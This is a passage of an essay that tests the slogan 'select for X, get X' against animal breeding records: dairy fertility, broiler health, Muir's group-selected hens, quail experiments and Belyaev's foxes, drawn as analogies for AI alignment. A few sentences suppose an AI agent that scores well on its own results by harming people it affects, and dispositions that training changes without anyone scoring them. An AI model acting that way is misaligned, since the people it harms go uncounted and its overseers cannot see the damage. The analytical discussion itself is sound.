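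The genetic variation has not run out. Ma and colleagues compared DNA from the unselected line with DNA from modern cows at some 46,000 points in the genome. At about 40% of these points, the frequency of a variant had shifted by ten percentage points or more, but they found no variant that selection had carried to 100%. The variants of *DGAT1*, a gene with a very large effect on milk, have hardly changed in frequency since the mid-1980s, because the variant that raises fat yield lowers the yields of milk and protein, and breeders wanted all three. Yields are still rising. Holstein cows born in 2020 gave 793 pounds (360 kg) more milk than those born in 2015, according to *2025 Base Change Resources* (2025) from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which calculates the official genetic evaluations of US dairy cattle.

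### Correlated response

Selection for one trait often shifts another that nobody chose. Breeders call this a correlated response. It can happen because a single gene affects both traits, or because a gene for one lies close to a gene for the other on a chromosome and the two usually pass to offspring together. For a selected trait X and an unselected trait Y, the change in Y per generation is

CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r_A × σ_PY

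Here i is the intensity of selection, and h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y. The genetic correlation, r_A, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genes that raise X also raise Y. σ_PY is the standard deviation of Y among the animals, in Y's units.

Let X be milk yield, with a heritability of 0.30, and let Y be the number of days a cow takes to conceive after calving, with a heritability of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 40 days. Suppose the genetic correlation is 0.4, so that genes for more milk tend to be genes for slower conception. An intensity of 1.4 corresponds to breeding from about the best fifth of the animals. Then

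CR = 1.4 × 0.55 × 0.20 × 0.4 × 40 ≈ 2.5 days

Each generation of selection for milk adds about two and a half days. That is too little for a farmer to notice, but ten generations would add about 25 days.

Selection for milk can worsen conception even though conception has low heritability, and that low heritability makes the damage slow to undo. A breeder who selected just as hard for quick conception instead of milk, judging each animal by a single record, would shorten the time to conception by 1.4 × 0.04 × 40 ≈ 2.2 days a generation, slightly less than each generation of milk selection had added.

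The genetic correlation in this example is on the high side. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (2022) cites a 2014 US estimate of −0.18 between pregnancy rate and protein yield, and averages from other studies that range from about 0.17 to 0.37 in size. The sign depends on whether a high score means good or poor fertility. At 0.18, fertility would worsen by about 1.1 days a generation. A correlated response can also be beneficial. If the same genes favour long life and fertility, a farmer who selects for one also gets some improvement in the other.

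### Fertility in dairy cows

The actual decline was larger than in the worked case. Ma and colleagues report that Holsteins in 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive than those in 1964. If a generation takes five years, the formula with the numbers above gives an increase of about 20 days over the same period.

In the Minnesota herd, pregnancy rates fell steadily in the selected line and stayed level in the unselected one, even though both were managed the same way. Ma and colleagues conclude that the decline was an indirect result of selection for milk.

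They also looked for the genes responsible and found 234 regions of the genome with signs of selection. Of these, 125 contained or lay near genes with known roles in fertility, 198 genes in all. This is suggestive but not decisive, because so many genes affect fertility that any 234 regions would probably have some in or near them. The stronger evidence is that, in the selected regions that held fertility genes, variants that raised milk yield were more likely to lower the pregnancy rate than variants across the genome as a whole.

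The US Department of Agriculture's first economic index for dairy cattle, introduced in 1971, included only milk and fat. The department added protein later that decade, and length of productive life and a measure of udder health in 1994, but it had no genetic evaluation for cow fertility until 2003. These criteria help explain the results VanRaden reports for the 1990s. Genetic merit for milk rose by 1,092 kg over the decade, while genetic merit for pregnancy rate fell by one percentage point, equivalent to about four more days between calving and conception.

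Scandinavian breeders used broader indexes. Sweden's national index already included 12 traits in 1975, and until 1994 the Scandinavian indexes were the only national ones to include health. VanRaden thinks a broader index might have reduced or avoided the American decline, which suggests that high yield did not make it inevitable. A broader index required no new principle, since the theory of how to select for several traits at once dates from the 1940s.

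### The selection index

A selection index turns an animal's merit on many traits into one number, so that breeders can choose parents by their overall value. USDA (2025) describes the current version of the main American index, Net Merit:

Net Merit = (value of trait 1 × animal's merit for trait 1) + (value of trait 2 × animal's merit for trait 2) + …

An animal's merit for a trait is its predicted transmitting ability, the expected difference from the breed average that it passes on to an average daughter. The value of a trait is the extra profit over a cow's lifetime from improving it by one unit while the others stay the same. In the department's worked example, a bull's daughters are predicted to give 114 pounds more fat than average in each lactation, which adds $571 at $5.01 a pound. They are also predicted to stay in the herd 5.1 months longer, which adds $153 at $30 a month, and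 to have a pregnancy rate 0.1 points lower, which subtracts 60 cents at $6 a point. With the other traits included, the bull scores $1,171.

At these prices, ten extra pounds of fat are worth more than a drop of eight points in pregnancy rate costs, which is equivalent to about a month's delay in conceiving. This comparison understates the value of fertility, because farmers send cows to slaughter when they fail to conceive, and the index counts most of that loss under productive life.

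An index favors bulls that are exceptions to the genetic correlation between milk and fertility, though the correlation itself remains. With a correlation of 0.4 or less, many bulls have daughters that are good at both, and an index ranks such a bull above one that excels at milk and fails at fertility. Yield improves somewhat more slowly as a result. When USDA added fertility and ease of calving to its index in 2003, VanRaden expected 2% more progress in total merit, worth $5 million a year nationally, and slightly less progress in yield.

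The weights have changed a good deal since 1971, according to USDA figures. Each entry is a percentage of the total weight, whether the index favours or penalises the trait.

| Year of index | Milk, fat and protein | Pregnancy and conception rates | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1994 | 74 | 0 | 26 |
| 2003 | 55 | 7 | 38 |
| 2010 | 35 | 11 | 54 |
| 2025 | 39 | 6 | 55 |

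Choosing the weights is harder than the arithmetic, because a breeder has to guess future prices. A calf conceived today will give milk in about three years, and her descendants for decades. VanRaden quotes the geneticist Jay Lush, who wrote in 1960 that doing this perfectly would need "prophetic ability of a high order". The 2021 version of Net Merit used a butterfat price of $2.10 a pound, but the average over the following years was $2.88, and the 2025 version moved weight from protein to fat.

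Breeders must also agree to use the index. Many preferred large cows, which win at shows, although large cows cost more to feed than they return once their milk is accounted for. Cows became larger during the 1990s, and Net Merit has penalised size since 2000. VanRaden attributes the undesired trends of the 1990s partly to the lack of evaluations for some traits and partly to breeders who were slow to adopt new evaluations.

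Net Merit corrects only the side effects that cost a farmer money. USDA notes that animal welfare may be a goal for society, but the index gives it no monetary value. Healthier cows score better because illness is expensive. A condition that hurt a cow without reducing her milk, shortening her life or requiring a vet would not affect her score.

### What happened to fertility after 2003

Cow fertility declined until the mid-2000s and has since improved, UW–Madison Extension reports. Genetics and farmers' adoption of timed insemination both helped. Timed insemination uses hormones to bring cows into season on a schedule, so nobody has to spot the right moment. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* (2021) reports that actual pregnancy rates had risen more steeply since 2000 than genetic merit had, which implies that management contributed. Genes still matter under the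 new methods. Among cows that had calved once and shared one breeding programme, the quarter with the best genetic merit for pregnancy rate conceived after 165 days on average, and the worst quarter after 195.

For years the official evaluations suggested that selection had done little more than stop the decline. Estimates published for the 2025 update put the genetic merit of Holsteins for pregnancy rate 0.2 points lower than five years earlier. USDA forecast that the next decade of selection on Net Merit would lower pregnancy rate by only 0.2 points, but would raise the rate of conception per insemination by 2.2 points. This was puzzling, because farmers had been selecting heavily for fertility and were seeing better results in their herds.

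The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) reports the two-year review that followed. Much of the trouble came from the voluntary waiting period, the time a farmer chooses to leave between a cow's calving and her next insemination. The old calculation assumed 50 days for every herd, with a grace period of 20 days, but farmers wait for different lengths of time, and their waiting periods have changed over the years. A cow whose farmer waited 90 days to inseminate her was bound to conceive late, and the old calculation could attribute some of that delay to her genes.

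The new calculation uses a separate waiting period for each herd and year, and for younger and older cows. It also raised the estimated heritability of pregnancy rate from 1.4% to 2.9%. The genetic trend, which used to look flat or even downward, now points upward. When the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding put the new system into use, the average Holstein bull in its comparison gained 1.22 points for pregnancy rate, according to its *August 2026 Evaluation Recap* (2026). The council's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) explains that the change shows only that the earlier system had counted effects of management as effects of genes, not that cows became more fertile.

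The revision strengthens the case that selection can repair a side effect. It also means that breeders relied for about two decades on estimates that had the direction of the trend wrong. It does not cast doubt on the original decline, because the two Minnesota lines were managed the same way and any error in accounting for management would have affected both.

### Broilers

Breeders have changed meat chickens far more than dairy cows. Researchers at the University of Alberta compared three strains by raising 180 chicks of each under the same conditions and on the same modern feed. One strain had not been selected since 1957 and another since 1978. The third was the Ross 308, a commercial broiler from 2005.

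| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 56 days (g) | 905 | 1,808 | 4,202 |
| Feed per gram of weight gained, to 56 days (g) | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Feed per gram of breast meat, days 22 to 56 (g) | 28.2 | 17.0 | 9.4 |

The birds shared housing and diet, so the differences between them are mostly genetic. The comparison slightly favored the modern bird because the researchers based the feed on recommendations for the Ross 308, and because the 1957 chickens scattered some of their feed, which made them look less efficient than they were. But in earlier experiments that raised old and new strains on both old and new diets, genetics also accounted for 85 to 90% of the change. In one of these, described in *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026), a broiler from 2001 reached 1.8 kg in 32 days, while a bird from the 1957 line took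 more than 100.

Breeders selected for breast meat as well as weight, and the birds changed shape. At five weeks, the main breast muscle makes up about 9% of body weight in a line unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18% in a modern commercial strain, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* (2026). In the Alberta photographs, the 1957 birds stand upright with long necks, while the 2005 birds stand with their legs wide apart and their heads pulled back, probably to balance the weight in front.

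Skeletal defects, lameness and heart trouble accompanied the faster growth. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* (2022) explains that the muscles of selected birds came to grow faster than the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen. The heart then has to force more blood through lungs with too little room for it. In some birds the right side of the heart fails and fluid collects in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. The problem is worst at high altitude, where there is less oxygen. When researchers compared two strains, the heavier one had more deaths from ascites. Fast growth raises the risk of heart failure, but the 2026 review of heart health cautions against concluding that it inevitably causes it.

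Farmers slaughter broilers at five or six weeks, but the parent birds must live for more than a year to produce eggs and chicks. The parents carry much the same genes for growth, so they have the same huge appetite that breeders wanted in broilers. If they ate freely, they would become too heavy to breed well, and many would go lame or die early. Breeding farms therefore ration their feed severely while they are growing up, and the birds are hungry much of the time.

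### How general the pattern is

In an often-cited 1998 review, Rauw and colleagues concluded that livestock selected for high production efficiency are more at risk of behavioural, physiological and immunological problems. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* (2012) gives the usual explanation, which is that an animal has limited energy and nutrients. If selection directs more of them to growth or milk, less may remain for resisting disease or coping with stress, and the traits most at risk are those missing from the breeding goal. The article also cites a poultry meta-analysis that found selection for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function.

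More recent reviews mostly agree. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) report in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* that livestock breeders neglected fertility, health and welfare because past goals centred on growth. They find the harm more pronounced in intensive systems. But yields are still rising, and they should have stopped by now if every gain had to come out of a fixed energy budget. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection* (2021) calls this a conundrum and suggests that plentiful feed may have hidden the limits. An animal that eats more can produce more without taking energy from other functions, at least until food runs short or its gut can't process any more.

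Management can hide side effects in the same way. Misztal and Lourenco's slides, *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, describe selection as an optimization process that brings gains in the chosen traits and losses in traits genetically opposed to them. They add that farmers make up for the losses by improving the animals' environment. Better barns and veterinary care can keep a herd looking healthy while its genetic resistance to disease declines. The unselected lines in Minnesota and Alberta can expose this kind of change, but most breeding programmes have nothing like them. The slides also list recent complaints from the industry, such as poorer survival in sows and greater sensitivity to heat in dairy cows. These reports are informal, and it is too early to say how many will be confirmed.

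### Whether the cases refute the slogan

Milk and meat yields are very strong evidence for "select for X, get X" if the phrase means that the measured trait moves in the chosen direction. The changes were very large and have continued for half a century, and the unselected lines rule out the main alternative explanation. The phrase is false if it means that nothing else the breeder cares about gets worse, because Holsteins took a month longer to conceive and broilers became prone to lameness and heart disease.

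How well selection worked depends on what a person wanted from it. A farmer in 1980 who wanted profit and selected for milk and fat did get more profitable cows, as VanRaden says of American selection in general. The measure was imperfect, and a better index would have brought more profit, but milk was a large part of what made a cow profitable. For someone whose goal included the animals' welfare, the results were worse, and the economics of the index don't ensure that they will improve.

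The fertility decline was an outer failure. The selection criterion left out fertility, which farmers also wanted, and selection then reduced it. A defender of the breeding reply can point out that this was predictable, since anyone with an estimate of the genetic correlation can use the formula for correlated response to forecast the decline before choosing any bulls. This supports Simplicia's more careful claim in *The Standard Analogy* that people can learn what a given set-up will produce. However, someone must first have thought of the second trait and measured it.

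Milk yield is not evidence about motivation, but appetite in broilers comes closer. Breeders selected for growth and got birds with a strong drive to eat. Presumably no chicken wants to grow, so the animal's motive still differs from the selection criterion, much as a human taste for sweetness differs from genetic fitness. The difference doesn't matter to the breeder, because a chicken can satisfy its appetite only by eating, which makes it grow. In the parent birds, growth stops being useful but the drive to eat continues.

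Broilers at high altitude are also an example of distribution shift. A heart that is adequate at sea level may fail in thin air, even though the bird's genes for rapid growth are the same. So a population can pass every test in the conditions where breeders select it and still have a weakness that appears only in other conditions.

### What the repairs depended on

Breeders corrected the fertility decline because they could see it. A cow that fails to conceive stops giving milk, and her owner pays for each further insemination. Farms already recorded calvings and inseminations, so researchers had millions of records to use when they decided to evaluate fertility. Because fertility has low heritability, one cow's history is weak evidence about her genes, but with so many records breeders could estimate a bull's genetic merit well from the average of several hundred daughters. If training changes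 a disposition in an AI model that nobody thought to score, there may be no such record.

New measures can be wrong even when the data are good. In August 2026 the council published its first evaluations of calves' resistance to respiratory disease. One bull came out 22 percentage points better than average, so extreme a result that the researchers began to look for a fault in their model. The council had not yet put the trait into any index, and it gave surprises like this as the reason for waiting.

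Repairing fertility also took time, which breeders had because late conception in cows is inconvenient but not catastrophic. Fertility had been falling for decades before the American index included it in 2003, and several more generations passed before the trend clearly improved. Breeders could keep adjusting the index's weights as results came in.

Selection has since become faster. DNA testing lets breeders choose a bull before he has any daughters in milk, and annual gains in Net Merit roughly doubled after 2010, from about $40 to $85. But evidence on fertility arrives no sooner. Under the new rules, the council waits until 36 months after a cow's birth to count her pregnancy records, so that cows that conceive slowly enter the evaluation at the same time as those that conceive quickly. By the time a popular young bull's daughters reach that age, breeders may already be using his sons.

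## Egg production: hens that lay more at their neighbours' cost

The formulas for milk and meat treat an animal's record as the result of its own genes and its surroundings. When a laying hen shares a cage, her surroundings include other hens, whose behaviour depends partly on their genes. They compete with her for feed, and some peck out her feathers or kill her. A breeder who picks the best layer in each cage may therefore pick a hen that lays well partly because she makes her neighbours lay badly.

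### A gene that helps one hen and harms seven

Suppose hens live eight to a cage and each normally lays 250 eggs a year. A gene makes its carrier pushier at the feed trough. She lays 10 more eggs, and each of her seven cage mates lays 2 fewer. In a cage with one carrier, the carrier lays 260 eggs and the others lay 248 each. A breeder who compares them sees an advantage of 12 eggs and breeds from the carrier.

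But the carrier's 10 extra eggs have cost her neighbours 14. If the gene spreads until every hen has it, each hen gains 10 eggs from her own gene and loses 2 to each of her seven neighbours:

250 + 10 − (7 × 2) = 246

The breeder has chosen the best layer every time and now gets 4 fewer eggs per hen.

The effect of one animal's genes on the performance of its companions is an indirect genetic effect. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, add it to the ordinary kind of genetic effect to get an animal's total breeding value:

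total breeding value = A_D + (n − 1) × A_S

A_D is the effect of an animal's genes on its own performance, A_S is their effect on each companion's performance, and n is the group size. In a cage where every hen carries the gene for pushiness, the gene changes each hen's performance by 10 + 7 × (−2) = −4.

Harm to neighbours doesn't always make individual selection backfire. When cage mates are unrelated, choosing the best individuals moves the population's average up or down according to the sign of

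variance of A_D + (n − 1) × covariance of A_D and A_S

For the pushy gene, this is proportional to (10 × 10) + 7 × (10 × −2) = −40, so output falls. If the gene reduced each neighbour's output by only 1 egg, the result would be +30. Carriers would still harm their neighbours, but a cage full of them would lay 3 more eggs per hen, so breeding from the best layer would raise output.

Selecting individual hens for longer survival could lengthen or shorten the lives of the next generation. Ellen and colleagues used published genetic estimates for survival in flocks with cannibalism to calculate the effect of one generation of this selection, assuming unrelated cage mates. Purebred hens would live 9.7 days longer, but crossbred hens, which commercial farms keep, would live 8.1 days less, because the genes that helped a crossbred hen survive tended to shorten the lives of her cage mates.

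Housing relatives together reduces the advantage of hens that harm their neighbours, because their neighbours then share many of the genes for doing so. With full sisters in each cage, the predicted response in the crossbred hens changes from −8.1 to +8.1 days. Selecting whole cages of full sisters, rather than the best hens within them, raises it to +24.1 days.

According to *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits*, 22 to 37% of crossbred hens with intact beaks died by the end of the laying period, compared with 2 to 3% of hens from the same crosses with trimmed beaks. Trimming removes the tip of the beak so that pecks do less damage. Indirect effects made up 33 to 76% of the heritable variation in survival time. Beak trimming can hide a genetic problem without removing it, as good barns and veterinary care can in dairy farming.

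### Muir's hens

In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began breeding White Leghorns to live together in large cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes his method. He housed each sire family (the daughters of one cock) as a group, then used group selection, keeping or rejecting the whole family. A hen that lays well by injuring her sisters lowers her family's score, which makes the whole family less likely to breed.

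| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died in the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total weight of eggs per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

"Eggs per hen housed" divides the eggs by the number of hens that started the year, so every early death lowers it. If the hens had survived for 348 days but laid at the old rate, each would have produced about 181 eggs. Roughly 90 of the 146 extra eggs therefore came from hens living longer, and the rest from faster laying. Individual eggs were no heavier. The speed surprised Muir most, since most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

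Muir also kept an unselected control line, but in single-bird cages, where hens could not peck each other. Mortality there was 9.1% in the sixth generation. The selected hens survived in group cages about as well as the unselected hens did alone, which suggested to Muir that the selected hens no longer needed beak trimming. But this control does not show how unselected hens would have fared in group cages during the same years, so some of the fall in deaths could reflect changes in lighting, disease or management between generations. Cannibalism is very sensitive to conditions, and Ellen and colleagues cite a later experiment in which survival differed by 20% between two locations for hens of the same generation.

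In a second experiment, Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also titled *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, compared the selected line after seven generations with the control line and a commercial strain. They housed hens of all three stocks, with beaks intact, in single cages and in cages of twelve. In the cages of twelve, the selected hens threatened and fought each other least, and the commercial hens most. As young adults in single cages, the three stocks behaved alike, so a breeder who watched them only there would have missed the difference.

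Craig and Muir also tested birds in paired contests. Selected and control hens did not differ, but selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them. Selection had produced hens that lived together more peacefully in a cage, but not chickens that were gentle in general. Muir selected on how well a cock's daughters survived and laid, which placed no direct limit on how the cock's sons behaved towards a rival.

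The main practical result still held. A later review, *Improving animal well-being through genetic selection* (Muir and Craig, 1998), describes a strain with much less feather pecking and cannibalism than the control and no loss of productivity.

### The parable

The hen example entered the AI debate through Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, which took it from a blog called GreyThumb. The post compares the hens with employees of Enron, the American energy trading company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron scored its employees individually each year, dismissed the bottom tenth and paid the top performers lavishly. Yudkowsky argues that this favoured people who gamed the figures or undermined their colleagues, just as choosing the best layers favoured hens that got ahead by pecking others. He concludes that people who set up a selection process get whatever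 that process favours, which may be far from what they had in mind. Davis's pessimist, Doomimir, uses the hens in the same way.

Most of the post's numbers are close to Muir's. In the post, survival rises from 160 days (169 in Muir) and egg mass rises from 5.3 to 13.3 kg (5.1 to 13.4 in Muir). The post also reports that by 58 weeks of age, 20% of the selected hens had died, compared with 54% of a control group and 89% of a commercial line with unclipped beaks.

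The post is less accurate about the history. Muir started in 1982, and breeders had been using family records for decades before that, whereas the post claims that before 1995 they simply bred from the top individual performers or their parents. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes an index, devised by Lush, that combined an animal's own record with its family's average. The family average received more weight when the trait was less heritable. Later statistical methods improved on Lush's weights. But the post is right that breeders' theory had no term for a hen's effect on her neighbours, because all of these methods assumed that each animal performed independently of the others.

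The post also suggests that individual selection for eggs made hens so violent that farmers had to clip their beaks or cage them alone, but this causal claim is harder to support. Testing it would require dividing one population, selecting part of it on individual egg records, leaving the rest unselected, and then housing both in groups. None of the three stocks that Craig and Muir compared was an individually selected line from the same base population. Their commercial hens fought the most, but they had a different ancestry, and commercial breeders select for many traits besides egg number. The comparison therefore shows that commercial breeding had failed to produce a peaceful hen, but not that selection for eggs had made hens aggressive.

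Later accounts include the missing line, which was bred by individual selection. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) says that the earlier hen research compared individual and group selection from the same base population, and that survival deteriorated under individual selection. The most dramatic account is *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, an essay by the biologist David Sloan Wilson published by ProSocial World. It says that Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, that egg production fell, and that the result after six generations was "a nation of psychopaths".

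Muir was in a good position to know what lines existed, but the account doesn't match the stocks described in 1996, possibly because the commercial strain came to represent individual selection. For example, Fahey's later *Neuroendocrine regulation of social stress in two genetic lines* compares the group-selected hens with Dekalb XL, "a commercial line individually selected for production".

### Did selection for eggs make hens aggressive?

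Quail provide the best experimental evidence that a selection programme can fail if it ignores birds' effects on their companions. Muir kept quail in groups of 16 and selected two lines for weight at six weeks. He ranked birds in one line only by their direct genetic effects, and in the other by their total breeding value, which also includes their genetic effects on companions. According to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, over six generations the line ranked by total breeding value gained about half a gram with each hatch, while the other line gained nothing and its deaths increased.

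In the follow-up experiment, Muir and colleagues ranked both lines by the same statistical method and changed only the housing. One line lived in half-sibling families and the other in groups of unrelated birds. The line in family groups gained 1.30 g per round of selection, and the other gained 0.13 g. Mortality was 6.6% in the family groups and 8.5% in the unrelated groups. Both responses were close to what the theory of indirect effects had predicted.

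These results make the parable's mechanism credible, but the trait was body weight rather than egg production. The conditions also encouraged competition, because the quail were fed only once a day and had limited room at the feeder.

The evidence on laying hens conflicts. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites research in which selection for more eggs and earlier laying produced hens that were more dominant and aggressive than unselected ones. It also cites evidence that hens that used their feed efficiently were less aggressive than inefficient ones. Fighting uses energy, so selecting for efficiency may also select against fighting. The effect on aggression may therefore depend on which production trait the breeder measures.

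Anderson, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Genetic Selection on Behavioral Profiles*, compared a commercial laying strain from the 1990s with three strains that Canadian researchers had founded from commercial hens in 1950, 1959 and 1972 and then bred at random. All the birds lived six to a cage, and observers recorded their behaviour from 22 to 90 weeks of age. The strains did not differ in aggression, feather pecking or fearfulness. Anderson and colleagues concluded that selection for production had not changed the hens' behaviour, which they presented as a disagreement with Muir and Craig.

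The study doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It included only 48 hens of each strain, in two replicates, and aggressive acts were so rare that it could easily have missed a real difference. The observers also used cages in which the number of hens stayed constant, which may have excluded the cages where hens had killed each other. And since the oldest strain came from hens that were already commercial in 1950, the comparison cannot detect any change caused by earlier breeding. Even so, if half a century of selection for egg production had made peaceful hens start killing each other, the study would probably have found some sign of it.

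Individual selection can favour animals that harm their companions, and in quail it has done so to the detriment of the trait being selected for. It is plausible but unproven that it made the egg industry's hens violent. The parable also simplifies which hens do the harm. Neil O'Sullivan, research director of the breeding company Hy-Line, told the poultry trade publication WATTAgNet that submissive hens stressed by a dominant one often inflict the worst injuries, by attacking her around the time she lays.

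### Whether ordinary breeding has the problem

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the chicken experiment "was specifically designed to elicit that effect", and that few farm animals live crowded into tiny cages with rivals. The commenter argued that breeders of animals and plants mostly ignore indirect effects, and yields still rise reliably every year.

The record of egg production supports the last point. *Evidence for genetic improvement of layer stocks of chickens during 1950-80* (McMillan, Fairfull and colleagues, 1990) compared strains from different decades and examined the results of independent tests. Hens began laying earlier, kept up their peak rate for longer and laid larger eggs, and their survival did not get worse. Breeders had selected these birds for several traits at once, and Anderson and colleagues list survival in crowded cages among the traits commercial companies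 selected for.

Narrower criteria did cause problems, though not bullying. *Continuous selection for egg production using short-term records* (1963) describes an Australian flock whose breeders wanted more eggs over the whole laying period but judged each hen only on her eggs up to 31 May, well before the end of her laying life. Production up to that date rose by about three eggs per generation and showed no sign of slowing. Total production to 72 weeks of age rose at first but then levelled off, because the hens were laying less after 31 May.

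The commenter's claim that breeders succeed while ignoring indirect effects needs qualifying. Companies that breed layers commonly judge a cock by how his daughters perform when housed together in small groups. Ellen and colleagues point out that this test includes the daughters' effects on one another, even if the statistical model has no term for them. So some of the reliable progress may have come from tests that unintentionally accounted for indirect effects.

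The same problem occurs in plantations, where trees compete for light and a tree can grow thick partly by shading its neighbours. Ellen and colleagues cite estimates for eucalyptus in which direct genetic effects accounted for 34 to 42% of the variation in trunk diameter. Once the effects on neighbouring trees were included, the variation that selection could use fell to between 5 and 8%. A forester who chose the thickest trunks would get much less wood than the ordinary heritability implies. In 2014, nobody knew how much social effects mattered in dairy cattle and broilers, because farms usually keep them in one large group, where existing methods could not separate the effects of an animal's own genes from those of its companions' genes.

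### How companies breed layers now

Hy-Line and a competitor, the Institut de Sélection Animale (ISA), test cocks through their commercial crossbred daughters. They put 5 to 12 daughters of the same cock in each enclosure, on ordinary farms and in several kinds of housing, WATTAgNet reports. Staff record egg production and quality, and score temperament partly by how strongly the hens react when someone walks in wearing overalls of an unfamiliar colour. ISA also keeps large groups of hens with untrimmed beaks under bright light, conditions meant to provoke pecking, and uses the results to help choose breeding stock. The pure-line birds the companies breed from still mostly live in individual cages, where staff can easily count each hen's eggs and identify every chick's parents.

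O'Sullivan said that long selection in groups had "dramatically reduced the incidences of feather pecking and cannibalism". This is a company's account of its own product, and the mortality of 22 to 37% in untrimmed crossbred hens shows that the problem persists in some flocks. Egg number remains the main aim, and ISA's research director described the goal as a hen that lays 500 eggs in one laying cycle.

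*Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* estimates progress by type of housing. Laying performance improves in single cages, group cages and practical farm conditions, except in the earliest stage of laying in group cages, where it barely changes. At later stages, the estimated gains in group cages are about half those in single cages. Progress measured on hens housed alone therefore carries over to hens housed in groups, but perhaps not in full.

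Selection against cannibalism was also slower in a commercial programme than it was for Muir. In an experiment within a breeding company's normal operations, Ellen and colleagues selected individually caged birds on the survival of relatives that lived in family groups. After one, five and six generations, hens from the line selected for long survival lived 26 to 29 days longer than those selected for short survival. Compared with unselected hens, they lived 13 and 19 days longer in two generations but 12 days shorter in another. Because hens die of pecking over many months, the company had to choose parents before most of the deaths, which limited how strongly it could select.

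### Flour beetles and the means to an end

Even when breeders score the whole group, it may reach a good score in a way they did not intend. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade selected whole populations of flour beetles, some for large numbers and some for small. According to Ellen and colleagues, selection worked in both directions, even though Wade had formed the groups at random. When he instead selected individuals to raise numbers, the populations shrank in the next generation.

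The larva-eating insects that Doomimir mentions are the populations selected for small numbers. They were selected only on the number of beetles, so cannibalism met the criterion as well as slower breeding would have.

Muir's criterion could similarly be met in two ways. A cage of hens can survive well because its hens seldom peck, or because they are good at avoiding or withstanding pecks. Ellen and colleagues treat these as separate genetic effects, one from the pecker and one from the victim, and selection on survival can act on both. Craig and Muir's observations show that Muir's hens did fight less, which could not have been inferred from the egg and mortality figures alone.

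### Which kind of failure it was

The bullying hen is an example of outer alignment failure, because she does what the score rewards but the score doesn't match what the farmer wants. The farmer wants eggs from the whole cage. The score counts every egg a hen gains by pushing others off the feed, but doesn't subtract the eggs they lose.

"Select for X, get X" can fail even in its weakest sense, that the measured trait moves in the chosen direction, when animals earn part of their scores at one another's expense. In the first quail experiment, six generations of selection for direct effects on weight produced no gain in weight. This is a more serious failure than the loss of fertility in dairy cows, because their milk yields did go up. Ellen and colleagues give the extreme case of fights between two animals. Each fight has one winner and one loser, so breeding from winners cannot raise the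 average number of wins.

There is also an inner gap, in the loose sense that applies to animals. A hen wants food or rank and has no interest in egg totals, just as a broiler wants to eat and has no interest in growing. But Muir did not have to make hens want a productive cage. He only had to change the unit he scored, which is a remedy for an outer failure. The aggressive males are closer to what worries writers on inner alignment, because the line did well in the setting Muir scored and behaved differently in a contest he did not score. They are still weak evidence, since fighting a rival hardly suggests a hidden plan.

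The repair supports the careful form of the breeding reply, in which people learn what a selection scheme will produce and design it accordingly. The theory of indirect effects explains why individual selection can fail and predicts which housing will help, and the quail responded much as it predicted. The parable is therefore a poor argument that breeders can never control what selection produces, though it is a better argument that choosing a criterion can be difficult even for a trait as easy to count as eggs.

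Muir also had advantages that a developer may lack. Dead hens are easy to notice, and a cage wall marks which birds a hen can harm. In a large flock nobody can easily tell which birds affect one another, and as of 2014 Ellen and colleagues knew of no attempt to select for better social effects in such flocks. A developer who rewards an AI agent for its own results faces a similar difficulty when the agent works among many people and other programs. The developer would have to find out which of them the agent had affected before the score could include the harm.

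## Dogs and farm foxes: selecting for a disposition

People have bred dogs and a few lines of foxes for how they behave towards people. Unlike a cow's milk yield, this behaviour may come from a motive. A fox that whimpers for attention when someone walks past its cage presumably wants something from that person, but its breeder still has to find out what it wants.

### The Siberian foxes

In 1959, in the Siberian city of Novosibirsk, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment in breeding for friendliness. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox farmed for fur, and selected them for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut joined him at the start and took over after he died in 1985. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the method.

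An experimenter offered each month-old pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. Each pup took the test once in a cage and once loose in an enclosure, where it could approach either the person or another pup. The tests continued monthly until the pups were six or seven months old. When the foxes reached sexual maturity, the staff put each one in a class:

- Class III foxes fled from people or bit when touched.
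- Class II foxes allowed handling but showed no friendliness.
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", sought people out, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The team added this class in the sixth generation because some foxes had outgrown the scale.

In a typical year the team bred from 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes, and they limited contact with people so that differences in tameness would come from genes. To check whether the differences were genetic, they gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between mothers that reacted differently to people. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to an experimenter.

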